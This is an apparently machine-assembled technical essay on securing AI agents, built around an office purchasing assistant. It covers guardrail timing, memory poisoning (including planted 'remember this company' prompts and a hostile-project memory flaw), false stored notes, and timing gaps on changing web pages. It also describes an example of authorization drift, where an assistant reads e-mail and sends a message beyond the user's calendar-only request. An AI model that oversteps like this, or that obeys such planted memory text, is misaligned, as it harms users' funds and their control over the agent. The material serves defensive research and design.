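Even when a check covers the right text, it may come too late. By default, an input guardrail in OpenAI's JavaScript SDK runs in parallel with the agent. OpenAI warns that the model may already have used tokens or run tools before the guardrail rejects the input. A blocking guardrail avoids this because it has to finish before the model starts.

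Let g be the time the check takes and T the time the agent needs for the whole task.

| | Blocking | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | g + T | The longer of g and T |
| Tool calls before the verdict | None | Any that the agent makes within time g |
| Model cost of a rejected request | None | Whatever the model used before the halt |

The choice between running the check first and running it in parallel matters more the sooner the agent does something irreversible. Suppose the check takes 1 second. If the purchasing assistant needs 40 seconds and pays at the end, running the check in parallel cuts the wait from 41 seconds to 40, and the only tool call likely to run before the check finishes is an early lookup, so the choice hardly matters. If a customer-service agent takes 2 seconds and cancels an order as its first step, running the check in parallel cuts the wait from 3 seconds to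 2, which a customer would notice, but the cancellation can go through before the check finishes.

OpenAI recommends blocking when the cost or risk of starting the agent is too high, and parallel running when speed matters more than "avoiding speculative work". That phrase describes wasted tokens better than it describes actions such as cancelling an order. If the guardrail trips after the agent has cancelled an order, the SDK raises an error and halts the run but does not restore the order. Parallel running is the default, but the input guardrail examples in both OpenAI guides turn it off, so developers who copy them get the safer mode.

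The standard fix for a check that finishes after the agent acts is to hold back actions with side effects until the check ends. This adds delay only if the agent reaches such an action before then. The fix assumes that the developer can tell which tools only read. A web request, for example, looks like a read but can send data out of the firm.

Amazon gives developers a similar choice for answers streamed in chunks. In synchronous mode, the guardrail checks each chunk before the program returns it. In asynchronous mode, the program sends chunks while the guardrail is still checking them, so a reader may see text that the guardrail later rejects.

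### Why the defaults are narrower

The vendors give reasons for these limits, and most are reasonable individually. OpenAI explains that input guardrails run only on the first agent because they are "intended for user input", and that developers configure them on each agent because different agents often need different ones. The guardrails run in parallel by default to minimise delay. AWS says that tool traffic lies outside the model boundary "by design", since its model-level guardrails focus on the prompts and responses the model handles. It adds that developers may want to skip trusted content such as their own system prompts. Microsoft leaves spotlighting off by default. Spotlighting has no direct charge, but the encoding lengthens every document, which can raise the bill or push a large document past the input limit. The model also occasionally confuses users by mentioning the encoding.

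This gap may exist partly because these products began as products for chat. AWS introduces its Converse guardrail as a way to protect conversational applications, and its running example is a program that makes playlists and must avoid heavy metal. In a plain chat program, checking the user's message and the model's reply covers nearly everything. Once the program also has a mailbox and a payment tool, the same two checks cover a small part of what the model reads and none of what it does.

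The defaults matter more because developers often can't assume that protections in one of a company's products carry over to another. OpenAI's Codex automatically reviews proposed actions, but applications that developers build with the Agents SDK do not inherit this review and need their own.

### A check at every entry and before every action

The direct fix is to check everything that enters the context and every action before it happens. AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense*, part of its agent security guidance, lists the entry points: user messages, tool outputs, messages from other agents, retrieved pages and documents, and memory. One unchecked entry point is enough to let hostile text in. AWS calls retrieved content the most commonly missed, and recommends that developers start by listing each of an agent's entry points with the control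 that covers it, so they can see which have none.

AWS's 2026 post shows one way to build this, using three hooks in a toolkit called the Strands Agents SDK. Hooks are pieces of code that a developer attaches to run automatically at set moments.

1. Before the agent starts on a message, a hook sends the user's text to the guardrail. If the guardrail objects, the hook replaces the message, so the model never sees the original.
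2. Before each tool call, another hook examines the parameters that the model has chosen and can cancel the call.
3. After each tool call, a last hook examines the result and can replace it with a notice that the guardrail blocked it.

For the purchasing assistant, the third hook examines the e-mail about the renewal and the second examines the payment. Neither requires changes to the tools. The sample code examines only text, however, so a rule about the size of a payment, which may well be a number, needs separate code. The code also submits tool results under the guardrail's policies for output, so a firm that relies on the detector for prompt attacks should make sure that the detector runs on those results, as AWS recommends for all retrieved content. If the firm limits each hook to named tools, as the post suggests for tools with different risks, a new tool has no check until someone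 adds its name.

Just before the assistant pays, it has taken in twelve items, made nine tool calls to fetch some of them, and is about to make a tenth. Checking every item and every call takes 22 checks, compared with three under the simplest settings. In a sample response in AWS's documentation, the guardrail took 240 milliseconds to assess one short sentence. That figure is an illustration, not a benchmark, and a long web page may take longer. At that rate, 22 checks in a row would add about five seconds, which is tolerable for a purchase that already takes many rounds of model reasoning. An agent that makes 300 tool calls would need about 600 checks, which would add nearly two and a half minutes.

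The cost of checking depends more on the length of the text than on the number of checks. If the guardrail is a language model, the developer pays for all the text it reads, and retrieved pages are usually much longer than the request that led to them. Base-64 encoding adds to the length by turning every three characters of plain English text into four.

Developers can save much of this by matching the check to the item. AWS recommends mixing AI-based checks with fast rule-based ones, such as testing that data has the expected format or that a value is on an approved list. A one-line test can confirm that the budget balance is a number, but the supplier's e-mail is free text, so a model has to read it. AWS also advises restricting an agent to approved websites and data sources where possible, which reduces the amount of text to check. Microsoft suggests exempting trusted sources from the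 scan for document attacks when false alarms are a problem. That saves more, but it is risky if the trusted source stores text from outsiders, as a mailbox or a customer database does.

False alarms may be the more serious problem. If each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless material and the errors are independent, a purchase with three checks has about a 3% chance of a false alarm, while one with 22 has about a 20% chance. For models, Foundry can flag a suspected risk and let the text through, but for agents its only option is to flag and block. AWS warns that vague definitions of forbidden topics cause false alarms on legitimate content, and that teams respond by weakening or disabling their guardrails. Adding checks everywhere may do little good if a firm then makes them all less sensitive.

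Keeping so many checks consistent also takes work. A separate guardrail for each step creates overhead that "scales poorly" across hundreds of agents, according to HKU SPACE's *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API*, another copied AWS text. The interface it announces lets a program choose the safeguards for each request instead. Microsoft also complained in June 2026 that every agent toolkit has its own kind of hook, so an organisation that uses several has to rewrite the same policy for each, and its security team has no single place to review the rules. Microsoft's answer is a shared standard, the Agent Control Specification, with five checkpoints covering input, the model, stored state, tool execution and output.

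Another way to avoid forgotten tools is to send all tool requests through one gateway and put the check there. Jinno (2026) reports in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* that, since about July 2026, developers can include Bedrock Guardrails in the policies of Amazon's AgentCore gateway and block requests there. The existing policy can then cover a new tool behind the gateway without anyone attaching a hook. This works only for tools that the agent can't reach by another route, and the gateway needs a rule for what happens when the check fails. For authorised security testing, where a wrong action can do great damage, OpenAI advises developers to "fail closed", meaning that the action does not go ahead if the review times out or is unavailable. Under that rule, a failure in any check the agent has to wait for can stop its work.

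Even when checks cover more inputs, each check may lack context. Microsoft points out that classifiers often receive only an isolated piece of text, with no information about which tool is about to run or what the agent has read so far. On its own, the supplier's e-mail may look like an ordinary notice about a new bank account. It looks more suspicious beside item 10, the firm's record of where this supplier gets paid, but a check that reads the twelve items one at a time never compares the two.

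## Stored notes and later messages that pass a check and do harm afterwards

A check can correctly find a piece of content harmless on its own, yet that content can still do harm in combination with something the agent reads or does later. The check misses this harm because it runs before the later input or action exists. This isn't a TOCTOU flaw, because the content doesn't change after the check, and it isn't a case of late content, because the content was checked.

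At the architecture firm, this could happen with the note about last year's payment, which the assistant saved in one session and reads in another. It could also happen with two ordinary messages that together give the assistant more freedom than the manager intended, or with a series of tool calls that are each permitted but lead the assistant far from its task.

### Second-order injection

A harmful stored note works much like second-order injection, an older attack in which a program saves an attacker's text safely but later pastes it into a database command. For example, a shop's website might save a customer's name from a form and, months later, run a command hidden in it.

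*Static Detection of Second-Order Vulnerabilities in Web Applications* (Dahse and Holz, 2014) describes a program that looks for such flaws by connecting the places where an application's source code writes to storage with the places where it reads the data back. The program found 159 of them in six popular web applications. A reviewer who looked only at the form or only at the later command could easily have missed them.

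Agents also place too much trust in stored text. *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that retrieval ranks memories by similarity without checking whether they can be trusted, so planted text can rank as high as a genuine memory.

The remedy for SQL injection does not carry over to language models. For databases, MITRE recommends parameterised queries, which automatically keep data and code apart, so the programmer doesn't need to know who typed the saved name. David C says SQL injection is now rare on websites because of better defaults and approaches. Language models have no such separation, so an agent's developer has to consider what each note contains and where it came from.

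Agents are also more vulnerable than databases because a note can mislead an agent just by being false, while a stored name harms a database only if it contains a command.

### Memory poisoning in practice

In memory poisoning, an outsider gets text into an agent's long-term memory so that it influences later sessions. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that ordinary businesses were trying this as a form of marketing. In 60 days of reviewing links in e-mail traffic, its researchers found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, in fields including finance and health. The prompts were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

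This text arrives as the user's own opening request, the one place that even the simplest guardrail settings check. But a request to summarise a page and remember its publisher doesn't look dangerous, since people often ask assistants to remember things. If the office manager had clicked such a button on a software seller's blog, the assistant might later favour that seller at the next renewal, and the manager would have no reason to connect the two events.

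Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and found that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Its protections in Copilot include filtering known injection patterns, separating the user's instructions from outside content, and letting users view and delete saved memories. In several cases, Microsoft's researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

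Cisco's researchers found a more serious flaw in Claude Code, named MemoryTrap. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, describes how it could affect a routine job. A developer asks the agent to help with an untrusted code project and approves installing the other software the project needs. Hostile text from the project could then reach the agent's persistent memory and influence its work in later sessions and on other projects.

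After Cisco reported the flaw, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, so they no longer have the authority of the model's core instructions. The fix was in place by April 14, 2026, when Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) described the method as disclosed and fixed.

This change makes a poisoned note less powerful but doesn't stop anything from writing one. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the machine's user and any script that runs as that user, and that users are responsible for vetting the software they install. That position is defensible, but the user in this scenario approved an installation and probably didn't know it could rewrite the agent's memory.

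### The missing step between saving and relying

In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue that a stored note should be validated before the agent relies on it. A new note would stay in quarantine until the system had checked that its source is trustworthy and that whoever authorised it still has that authority. Most memory stores have no such step, so a note is available for use as soon as the agent saves it.

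In the survey, Ding and colleagues classified 435 works by the stages of a note's life they address. Retrieval appeared in 269 and writing in 200, but validation in only 87, most of which handled it implicitly by filtering at retrieval. Only 27 offered any way to undo the effects of a bad note. They present the collection as a scoped map, not a census, and counted a work under a stage if it touched that stage at all, so the exact proportions mean little, but the imbalance is large enough to take seriously.

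Validation also requires more than a note's content. In the survey's model, a note consists of its content and seven other fields, including who authorised it, where it applies, where it came from, and whether it is evidence, a preference or a commitment to act. Most systems explicitly represent only the content. The purchasing assistant's note might therefore contain a bank account number but no record that the number came from an e-mail, or that it was only evidence of how the firm once paid.

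### Testing the fixes on the stored note

Suppose the note gives the wrong bank account, because the assistant took the number from an e-mail by someone posing as the supplier.

A filter that checks for hostile instructions when a note is written would probably pass the note, since it contains none. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested this with plain false statements, such as the wrong number of playlists for a user, on Aegis, an open-source memory layer that Karunanidhi's company builds. Its filter caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test but blocked none of the 360 false notes. Those notes made up 1.2% of the stored material and cut accuracy on LongMemEval, a standard test of long-term memory, from 85% to 30%.

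Karunanidhi argues that a better filter of the same kind wouldn't help, because it would already need the right answer to detect the false one. That seems correct for an account number, since a wrong one looks as plausible as a right one.

A stricter rule about what to save may do more. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that attacks succeeded much less often against OpenClaw, an agent that saves conservatively, than against another agent, Hermes, although the comparison used only one language model. If the firm's assistant never saved bank details, it would not have stored this note. The firm would lose little, because it already keeps those details in its supplier records.

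Rerunning the same filter when the agent reads a stored note achieves little, but by then the system may have something to compare the note with. *MemPoison* (2026) found that existing defences reduce the harm from records that are dangerous in themselves, but still miss harm that appears only when the agent retrieves several records together or when a later event triggers a record. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) also warns that entries which pass individually can conflict once the agent combines them.

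In the purchasing example, a check that compared the note with item 10, the firm's own payment record, would find two different account numbers and could stop the payment. In a June post on protecting Copilot's memory, Microsoft (2026) similarly recommends treating retrieval as "a risk decision" and reassessing each memory for relevance, freshness and tampering before use. The account check works only because the firm has an independent record, which it may not have for a note about which seller is most reliable.

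The table of the assistant's context lists the note's source as "the assistant, in an earlier session". That correctly identifies who wrote the note but doesn't show where the account number came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls this laundering, in which an agent rewrites an outside page in its own words and the result looks like the agent's own memory. The proposed solution is to bind the origin to the note when the note is written, in a way that later summaries can't remove.

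A cryptographic signature on the note is not enough. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) explains that a signature proves that an authorised component wrote an entry, but not that the entry is true. Here that component is the assistant, which was deceived. Labels can also be wrong from the start. In the marketing campaign, the planted request came through the user's own input, so a simple label would have given it the user's level of trust.

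Even a correct label is hard to use well. Aegis ranks notes partly by their similarity to the question and lowers the score of those from untrusted sources. Other things being equal, a trusted note ranks above an untrusted one if

p > w × d,

where p is the penalty, w is the weight given to similarity, and d is the untrusted note's lead in similarity. With the original settings, the penalty could overcome a lead of at most 0.175. Phrasing the false notes like the expected questions gained them 0.32, so the defence had no measurable effect.

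Karunanidhi then raised the penalty to 0.245. Since w was 0.45, this could overcome a lead of about 0.54. In a test where most untrusted notes were harmless, the change raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70%. But when the correct answers themselves came from untrusted sources, the ranking excluded them on all 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. The architecture firm would have the same problem, because much of what it knows about a supplier comes from the supplier. Karunanidhi suggests controlling how much of the retrieved material may come from each kind of source, instead of penalising scores, but has not built this.

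**Expiry.** An expiry date limits how long a note can do harm. But the firm renews its licence once a year, so a six-month expiry would delete every payment note before its first use, and an 18-month expiry would leave the false note in place for the next payment. Expiry works better for facts that go out of date quickly than for facts the agent seldom needs.

Deletion may also be incomplete. Ding and colleagues found that many systems "forget" by gradually lowering a note's rank, so a close enough query can still retrieve it. Even when a user deletes a note outright, its content may survive in a summary the agent wrote earlier. If the assistant had copied the account number into a general note on suppliers, that copy would remain after the original expired.

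### One message or the whole conversation

The same problem can arise within a single session. Suppose the manager tells the assistant that it can buy any drawing licence under $600 without asking again. An hour later, the manager writes, "Do the same for everyone in the office." Each message is reasonable on its own, but together they authorise an unspecified number of purchases without confirmation. With 20 employees, the bill could approach $12,000. A check applied only to the second message can't detect that "the same" includes permission to skip confirmation.

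Attackers can also spread an attack over several messages, and Microsoft considers defences that check one turn at a time insufficient for systems with memory. The cheaper setting that AWS suggests for Bedrock assesses only the latest message, so it is a poor fit for an agent that can spend money.

Judging the whole conversation costs more. If n items of equal length arrive one at a time, a check that reads each item once processes n items' worth of text. A check that rereads everything after each arrival processes

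1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2.

This is 78 instead of 12 for the assistant's 12 items, and 45,150 instead of 300 for 300 items. Reusing earlier computation, as Codex does, can reduce the work. So can keeping a running summary, but the summary may leave out a detail that matters later.

A fuller view doesn't settle what the manager meant, either, because the firm may really want 20 licences. When a conversation is ambiguous in this way, the check should usually lead to a question for the manager, since an outright refusal could block a legitimate purchase. The view also covers only this year's conversation, which includes the stored note but not the fraudulent e-mail that the assistant read in last year's conversation.

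### Authorization drift

Tool calls can combine in a similar way. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant with standing access to a calendar, e-mail and internal messages. A user asks it to check the calendar for free meeting slots, without reading related messages or contacting anyone. The assistant reads the calendar, searches the e-mails for background, infers a conflict, and sends a message to reschedule a meeting. The system permits each call, but the user authorised only the calendar read.

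Zhang and colleagues call this authorization drift. Their remedy, Runtime Authorization Consistency (RAC) checking, runs in the program that issues the agent's tool calls.

1. A trusted part of the system supplies a grant for the session, which sets out who is acting and which actions, resources and purposes the task covers.
2. When the model proposes a call, RAC works out from the program's own records what the call would do. It doesn't accept the model's explanation as evidence.
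3. RAC traces the call's inputs to an earlier accepted step and loads the permissions that remained after that step.
4. It allows the call only if those permissions cover it. A blocked call never runs, and later calls can't use it as support.

Permissions can stay the same or shrink at each step, but they can't grow. If B is the set of actions permitted before a step and C is the set that the step allows afterwards, the new set is B ∩ C, the actions in both. In the calendar example, RAC lets the assistant read the calendar but blocks the e-mail search, so the assistant never reaches the message.

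The main test used 1,248 constructed workflows, of which 1,008 contained a step that the system should block.

| Check | What it examines | Unsafe workflows missed |
|---|---|---|
| Entry only | The initial grant | 841 |
| Tool list | Whether the tool is approved | 789 |
| Resource history | Whether the grant or an accepted step covers the resource | 624 |
| Tool list and resource history | Both of the above | 509 |
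| RAC | Permissions inherited from accepted steps | 0 |

Checking only at the start missed 83% of the unsafe workflows. RAC missed none, but the correct answers came from the same rules that RAC enforces, so this result shows only that the program follows its specification. A fairer test used 300 workflows planned by a language model that had no access to RAC or to the correct answers. Among decisions where the right answer followed from explicit facts, RAC blocked 207 of the 223 unsafe steps it encountered, or 92.8%, compared with 68.8% for the best alternative. It blocked no legitimate steps in that sample. In the main test, 99% of RAC's checks took under 0.4 milliseconds, although permanent storage and logging would add to this.

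These experiments don't measure how often agents drift in real use. RAC also depends heavily on the grant but doesn't derive it from the user's words, so someone would have to turn "renew the licence if the price is at most $600" into a precise set of permissions. The manager's later messages about the budget and the receipt might require changes to that set, and a message withdrawing permission would require them.

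The prototype would probably also block the legitimate purchase, because it requires all the inputs to a call to come from one earlier step. The payment combines a price from the supplier's page, a balance from the accounting system and an account number from the supplier records. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the prototype can reject harmless combinations like this and say that supporting them needs an explicit rule for merging permissions.

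RAC offers some protection against the false note because it accepts support only from steps in the current session. If the firm registered bank accounts as resources, an account number from last year's note could justify a payment only if the grant or a verified result from this session also covered that account. This restriction would apply even if the number in the note were correct.

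## Facts and web pages that change between reading and acting

The purchasing assistant can overpay without any planted text or false note, simply because the price rises while it is deciding. Nobody has to attack it for this to happen. Sellers change prices, colleagues edit files, and advertisements finish loading while the model is still working. (Scripts and tool definitions that a person has approved can change in the same way.)

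### Why the gap is wide

An ordinary program can go from a check to an action in a tiny fraction of a second, but an agent has to run a large model in between. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) timed an agent that operates a desktop computer by looking at a screenshot, choosing an action, then clicking or typing. Over ten tasks from OSWorld, a test suite of everyday computer work, the delay between screenshot and action averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. Jiang and colleagues say one round of reasoning typically takes 5 to 15 seconds.

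The delay matters more when the information changes often. Suppose the supplier's page updates its price every 10 seconds and the assistant reads it at a random point in that cycle. If the assistant acts d seconds later, where d is at most 10, the chance that it acts on an old price is d/10. That is 65% for a delay of 6.5 seconds and 1% for a delay of 0.1 seconds.

Jiang and colleagues found an everyday example on the Forbes homepage. Shortly after the page finishes loading, an advertisement appears over part of the area where a reader would click. A person would notice the advertisement and avoid it, but an agent that has already chosen where to click may open it.

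Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, estimated how often agents act on outdated screens in ordinary use. On a sample of 100 OSWorld tasks, two models each did so in about 17% of their steps, even though OSWorld's screens are mostly static. Most of those steps probably did no harm. Adding a monitoring system cut one model's share from 17.4% to 8.3%, but its success rate rose only from 66.3% to 68.0%, which is within the variation between runs.

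### Gaps between one tool call and the next

Agents that use tools instead of a screen have the same problem, because a later call often relies on what an earlier one returned. Lilienthal and Hong studied this with the TOCTOU-Bench test suite, which borrows its simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks from AgentDojo. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo pairs users' tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the data, in more than 900 combinations. It scores the outcome by checking the final state of the simulation, such as whether money has moved, instead of using a model to judge the result.

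Lilienthal and Hong kept the 66 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks that need at least two tool calls, and left out the malicious instructions. They checked each task's reference sequence of calls for an earlier call that reads something a later call assumes is unchanged. By this test, 56 of the 66 tasks were vulnerable.

That figure shows only how often the problem could occur, because the researchers labelled the sequences by hand and did not alter a mailbox or a balance to see what the agent would do. The tasks are also short. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo's tasks take 3.49 steps on average, and that only 6 of the 97 require an agent to revise its plan based on what it finds. Paying a bill described in a file, for instance, takes one call to read the file and another to send the money.

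In longer jobs, facts have more time to change after the agent reads them. The purchasing assistant makes three tool calls between reading the supplier's price and paying. Lilienthal and Hong measured an average of 1.70 seconds between paired calls in the chat environment. At that rate, the price would be nearly 7 seconds old at payment. Waiting for the manager's messages about the budget and the receipt could add minutes or hours.

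### Prompt rewriting, monitoring and tool fusing

One of the three defences Lilienthal and Hong tried was prompt rewriting, in which a model rephrases the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. For example, a request to see whether a file exists and then open it becomes a request to open the file only if it exists at that moment. Rewriting reduced vulnerable plans from 55 to 53 out of 66 and made no safe plan vulnerable. The researchers suspect that the tasks were too explicit to leave the planner much choice. The tools are probably another obstacle, because rephrasing a request can't combine separate tools for reading a balance and sending money into a single operation.

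In the monitoring defence, GPT-4o first reads all the tool descriptions and labels each ordered pair of tools that could form a check followed by a vulnerable use. A monitor then tracks the agent's calls and halts the agent when a labelled pair comes up. The defence detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in the reference sequences and 14% in the plans the agent made. It scored 0.62 and 0.57 respectively at telling vulnerable sequences from safe ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

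The monitor did badly because it had information only about what each tool does, while the people labelling the tasks also knew what the user wanted. GPT-4o was instructed to treat tools that act on unrelated resources as safe. A tool that reads a supplier's website and a tool that pays from the firm's bank account could easily seem unrelated, although the payment depends on the price on the website.

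Tool fusing, which runs a risky pair of tool calls as one combined tool, cut the average delay between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. However, the shorter delay starts from a second reading, not from the one the model used. In one published log, the user asks the agent to find the chat channel where Alice asked about a coffee mug and reply there. The agent lists the channels, reads the messages and writes its reply. The monitor recognises the listing and the sending as a risky pair only after the reply is written, and it substitutes a fused tool that lists the channels again and sends the reply.

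By that point the model has already chosen the channel and the words. It cannot reconsider them after the second listing, and the log contains no step that compares the two listings. If Alice had deleted her question in the meantime, the agent would presumably have replied anyway. A fresh reading protects the user only if the action depends on it. For example, a fused payment tool for the architecture firm would have to reread the price and block any payment above $600.

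Lilienthal and Hong report that the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8% with all three defences running. They don't explain how the 12% fits with their finding of vulnerable plans in 55 of the 66 tasks (83%). The 12% may count only the runs in which the monitor raised an alarm. The monitor detected 14% of the vulnerable plans, which is about 8 of the 55, and 8 out of 66 is 12%, but the paper doesn't confirm this reading. If it is right, both percentages leave out most of the vulnerable runs, and the improvement is a fall from about eight detected runs to five. The result is therefore weak evidence that the defences work.

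### Web pages that change under a browser agent

The other study in Rashidi's TOCTOU category did change pages while agents were working. Jiang and colleagues ran ten open-source agents on DynWeb, a test suite they built with nine artificial pages that change on a fixed schedule and five cases on real websites, including eBay, Yahoo Finance and Google Sheets.

| Kind of change | Examples | Artificial cases | Real cases | Agents that failed |
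|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A pop-up covers a link; a carousel moves on to another advertisement | 3 | 2 | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket price passes the user's limit; an item sells out | 4 | 3 | 10 of 10 |
| Expiry | A one-time password runs out; a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to block bots) times out | 2 | 0 | 10 of 10 |

In the ticket case, the user asks the agent to buy a ticket if it costs at most $600. The page shows $500, but the price rises to $700 while the agent is deciding. All ten agents failed this case. Seven failed all 14 cases, and the other three passed the five cases with layout changes but failed the remaining nine.

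These results show that agents handle badly timed changes poorly, but not how often such changes occur on the web. The failures vary in seriousness. In one real case, an agent fails if the Bitcoin price it reports has moved since it looked, which few users would mind. An expired password mainly stops the agent from finishing, although one that keeps retrying too slowly can get stuck or locked out.

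The seven agents that failed when the layout changed click a position on the screen, so if a pop-up takes over that position, the click lands on the pop-up. The three that resisted layout changes click an element in the page's underlying structure, such as a particular button. If the button moves, the click still goes to it, and if the button disappears, the action typically fails without hitting anything else. Reading the structure isn't enough. The agent Midscene receives a structured description of the page but clicks by position, and it failed every layout case.

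When an agent refers to a page element, it binds its action to that element, much as a Unix program binds its action to a file by using the file's handle instead of its name. But the order button is the same button at $540 and at $640, so the agent can press the intended button and still exceed the manager's limit. The submit button for a one-time password also stays in place after the password expires. To prevent these failures, the system must also bind the action to the price or to the password's validity.

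### Checking the page just before acting

Jiang and colleagues propose a defence called pre-execution validation, which works as follows.

1. When the agent observes the page, the system attaches two monitors that browsers already provide. One records elements that appear or disappear, changes to text, and changes to properties such as a link's destination or whether a button is disabled. The other records changes in the size of visible elements.
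2. Both monitors keep recording while the model decides what to do.
3. Immediately before the action, the system reads the records.
4. If they are empty, the action goes ahead. If they contain any change, the system cancels the action and alerts the user.

The researchers added validation to a sample agent published by OpenAI and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. They counted a case as triggered if the agent acted on an outdated page at least once. The agent triggered all 14 cases without validation and none with it. Validation added less than 0.05 seconds per round.

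They also tried warning the agent in the system prompt to be careful about page updates, but this made no measurable difference. The warning did not change the order of events, so the agent still chose its action based on the old page and carried it out on the new one.

The 0% figure means that the agent stopped acting on outdated pages, but it doesn't measure whether the agent completed its tasks. For example, an agent that stops and alerts the user when a one-time password expires has behaved safely without completing the login.

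About 0.13 seconds of exposure remained, because the final check and the action are separate commands and the browser reports changes with a slight lag. An attacker could in principle make the page change within that interval, but can't see when the model will finish thinking. Let w be the length of the exposure and r the range over which the thinking time varies. If all thinking times in that range are equally likely and w is smaller than r, a single change has at most a

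w/r

chance of landing in the exposure. With w = 0.13 seconds and r = 5 seconds, that is 2.6%. When Jiang and colleagues simulated two kinds of attacker, with 1,000 attempts each, the attackers succeeded two and three times. The real rate was thus well below the bound, at 0.2% to 0.3%. That is a small risk for a stray click on an advertisement, but a firm whose agents make thousands of payments might want something stricter.

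### False alarms from harmless changes

Cancelling the action after any recorded change is safe but crude. The monitors ignore cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour, but a refreshed advertisement or a moving widget can still trigger them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this but do not measure how often it happens. On some pages, this rule could stop the agent from ever acting. For example, if a page changes every 5 seconds and the agent needs 6.5 seconds to decide, the monitors will always record a change before the agent is ready to act.

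Xu tested a similar check for desktop agents. Just before each click, the system takes a new screenshot and compares it with the one the agent used, both around the target and across the rest of the screen. It also looks for new windows with suspicious titles. The whole check takes less than 0.1 seconds. It raised no false alarms in 30 quiet trials and stopped all 180 attacks that visibly changed the screen, but it stopped almost none of the 45 attacks that changed what a click would do without changing how the page looked. Monitors that read the page's structure are better suited to catching those attacks, but they can't detect a window from another program that covers the browser.

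Thirty trials on a quiet desktop are weak evidence of how Xu's check would perform on a busy website. Su and colleagues ran their own version of it on 49 tasks with live content, such as dashboards, carousels and games. The success rate fell from 39.5% to 33.3% with a larger model and from 34.7% to 32.0% with a smaller one. The second drop is small compared with the variation between runs, but neither model improved. According to the researchers, comparing pixels can't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that makes the click wrong.

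A language model could make that distinction, but the check would be slow. Xu estimates that querying a second large model would add about 5 seconds, nearly as long as the original delay, and the screen could change again in that time. Su and colleagues instead trained a very small model (0.8 billion parameters) to monitor the screen continuously. It answers fixed questions, such as whether the element the agent is about to click is still there, and simple rules use its answers to decide whether to cancel the click. The system can also interrupt the agent's reasoning when a new dialog or error appears, so the agent doesn't finish an outdated plan.

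On the live tasks, this system raised the larger model's success rate from 39.5% to 44.2% but left the smaller model's at 34.7%. The gain is about as large as the variation between runs, so it is only suggestive. There is clearer evidence that the check catches bad clicks. When the researchers switched off the part that cancels clicks, the share of targeted actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%. However, if the screen changes faster than the agent can reason, every observation is out of date by the time the agent acts, and no check can fix that.

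For the purchasing assistant, a narrower check would work better than any of these. It would read the price again, compare it with the $600 limit and ignore everything else on the page. A new banner or a price rise to $560 would not stop the purchase. But someone has to specify which facts the action depends on, which is easy for a price limit and hard for a request to choose the most suitable supplier.

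### Warnings compared with fresh information

Once a system detects a change, it can warn the agent or give it the new information. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) compared these options in two simulated workplaces where facts changed without an attacker.

In the first, an agent had to book a clinic appointment by combining information from e-mails, a calendar and a booking site. After the site showed the agent a session's location, the location changed without an announcement, though the agent could look up the current record at any time. Without help, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 tasks. When the confirmation page included a reminder to check and a link to the record, it succeeded in 2 of 16. When the page also showed the current location, it succeeded in 15.

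In the second, the agent had to approve insurance claims for the correct amount:

approved amount = min(claim − deductible, current policy limit).

The policy limit changed after the agent had read it. A $900 claim with a $100 deductible, for example, should pay $800 under a $1,000 limit, but $600 if the limit has dropped to $600. Opus 5 checked the policy again without being reminded and got all 10 claims right. Claude Sonnet 5 got 1 of 10 right without help and 9 of 10 when the approval page showed the current policy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from 0 of 10 to 5 of 10 with the same help.

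The wording of the instructions may explain part of the difference in Opus 5's behaviour. The insurance task referred to the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic task did not include such a reminder. But Sonnet 5 and Gemini usually failed under the same insurance instructions, so wording alone isn't dependable. The samples are small, and after correction for multiple tests, the gain for Opus 5 in the clinic task was still statistically significant but the gain for Sonnet 5 was not.

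*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) reports a similar pattern with files. The paper counts a tool result as stale if it remains in the context but the same read would now return something different. In each of 40 question-answering tasks, the agent read a file containing a false statement, and the researchers restored the correct text immediately afterwards. The agent then had to answer according to the corrected file.

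| Help given to the agent | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| A notice that the file has changed | 26 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| A required look at the differences | 36 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Automatic repair of the context | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

Concord, a system that repairs outdated context automatically, records which source each tool result came from and watches that source for changes. If a change is small, it replaces the old text in the context with the new text, but if the change is large, it removes the old text and tells the agent to read the source again. Making the agent inspect the differences instead used 70% to 115% more tokens, depending on the model.

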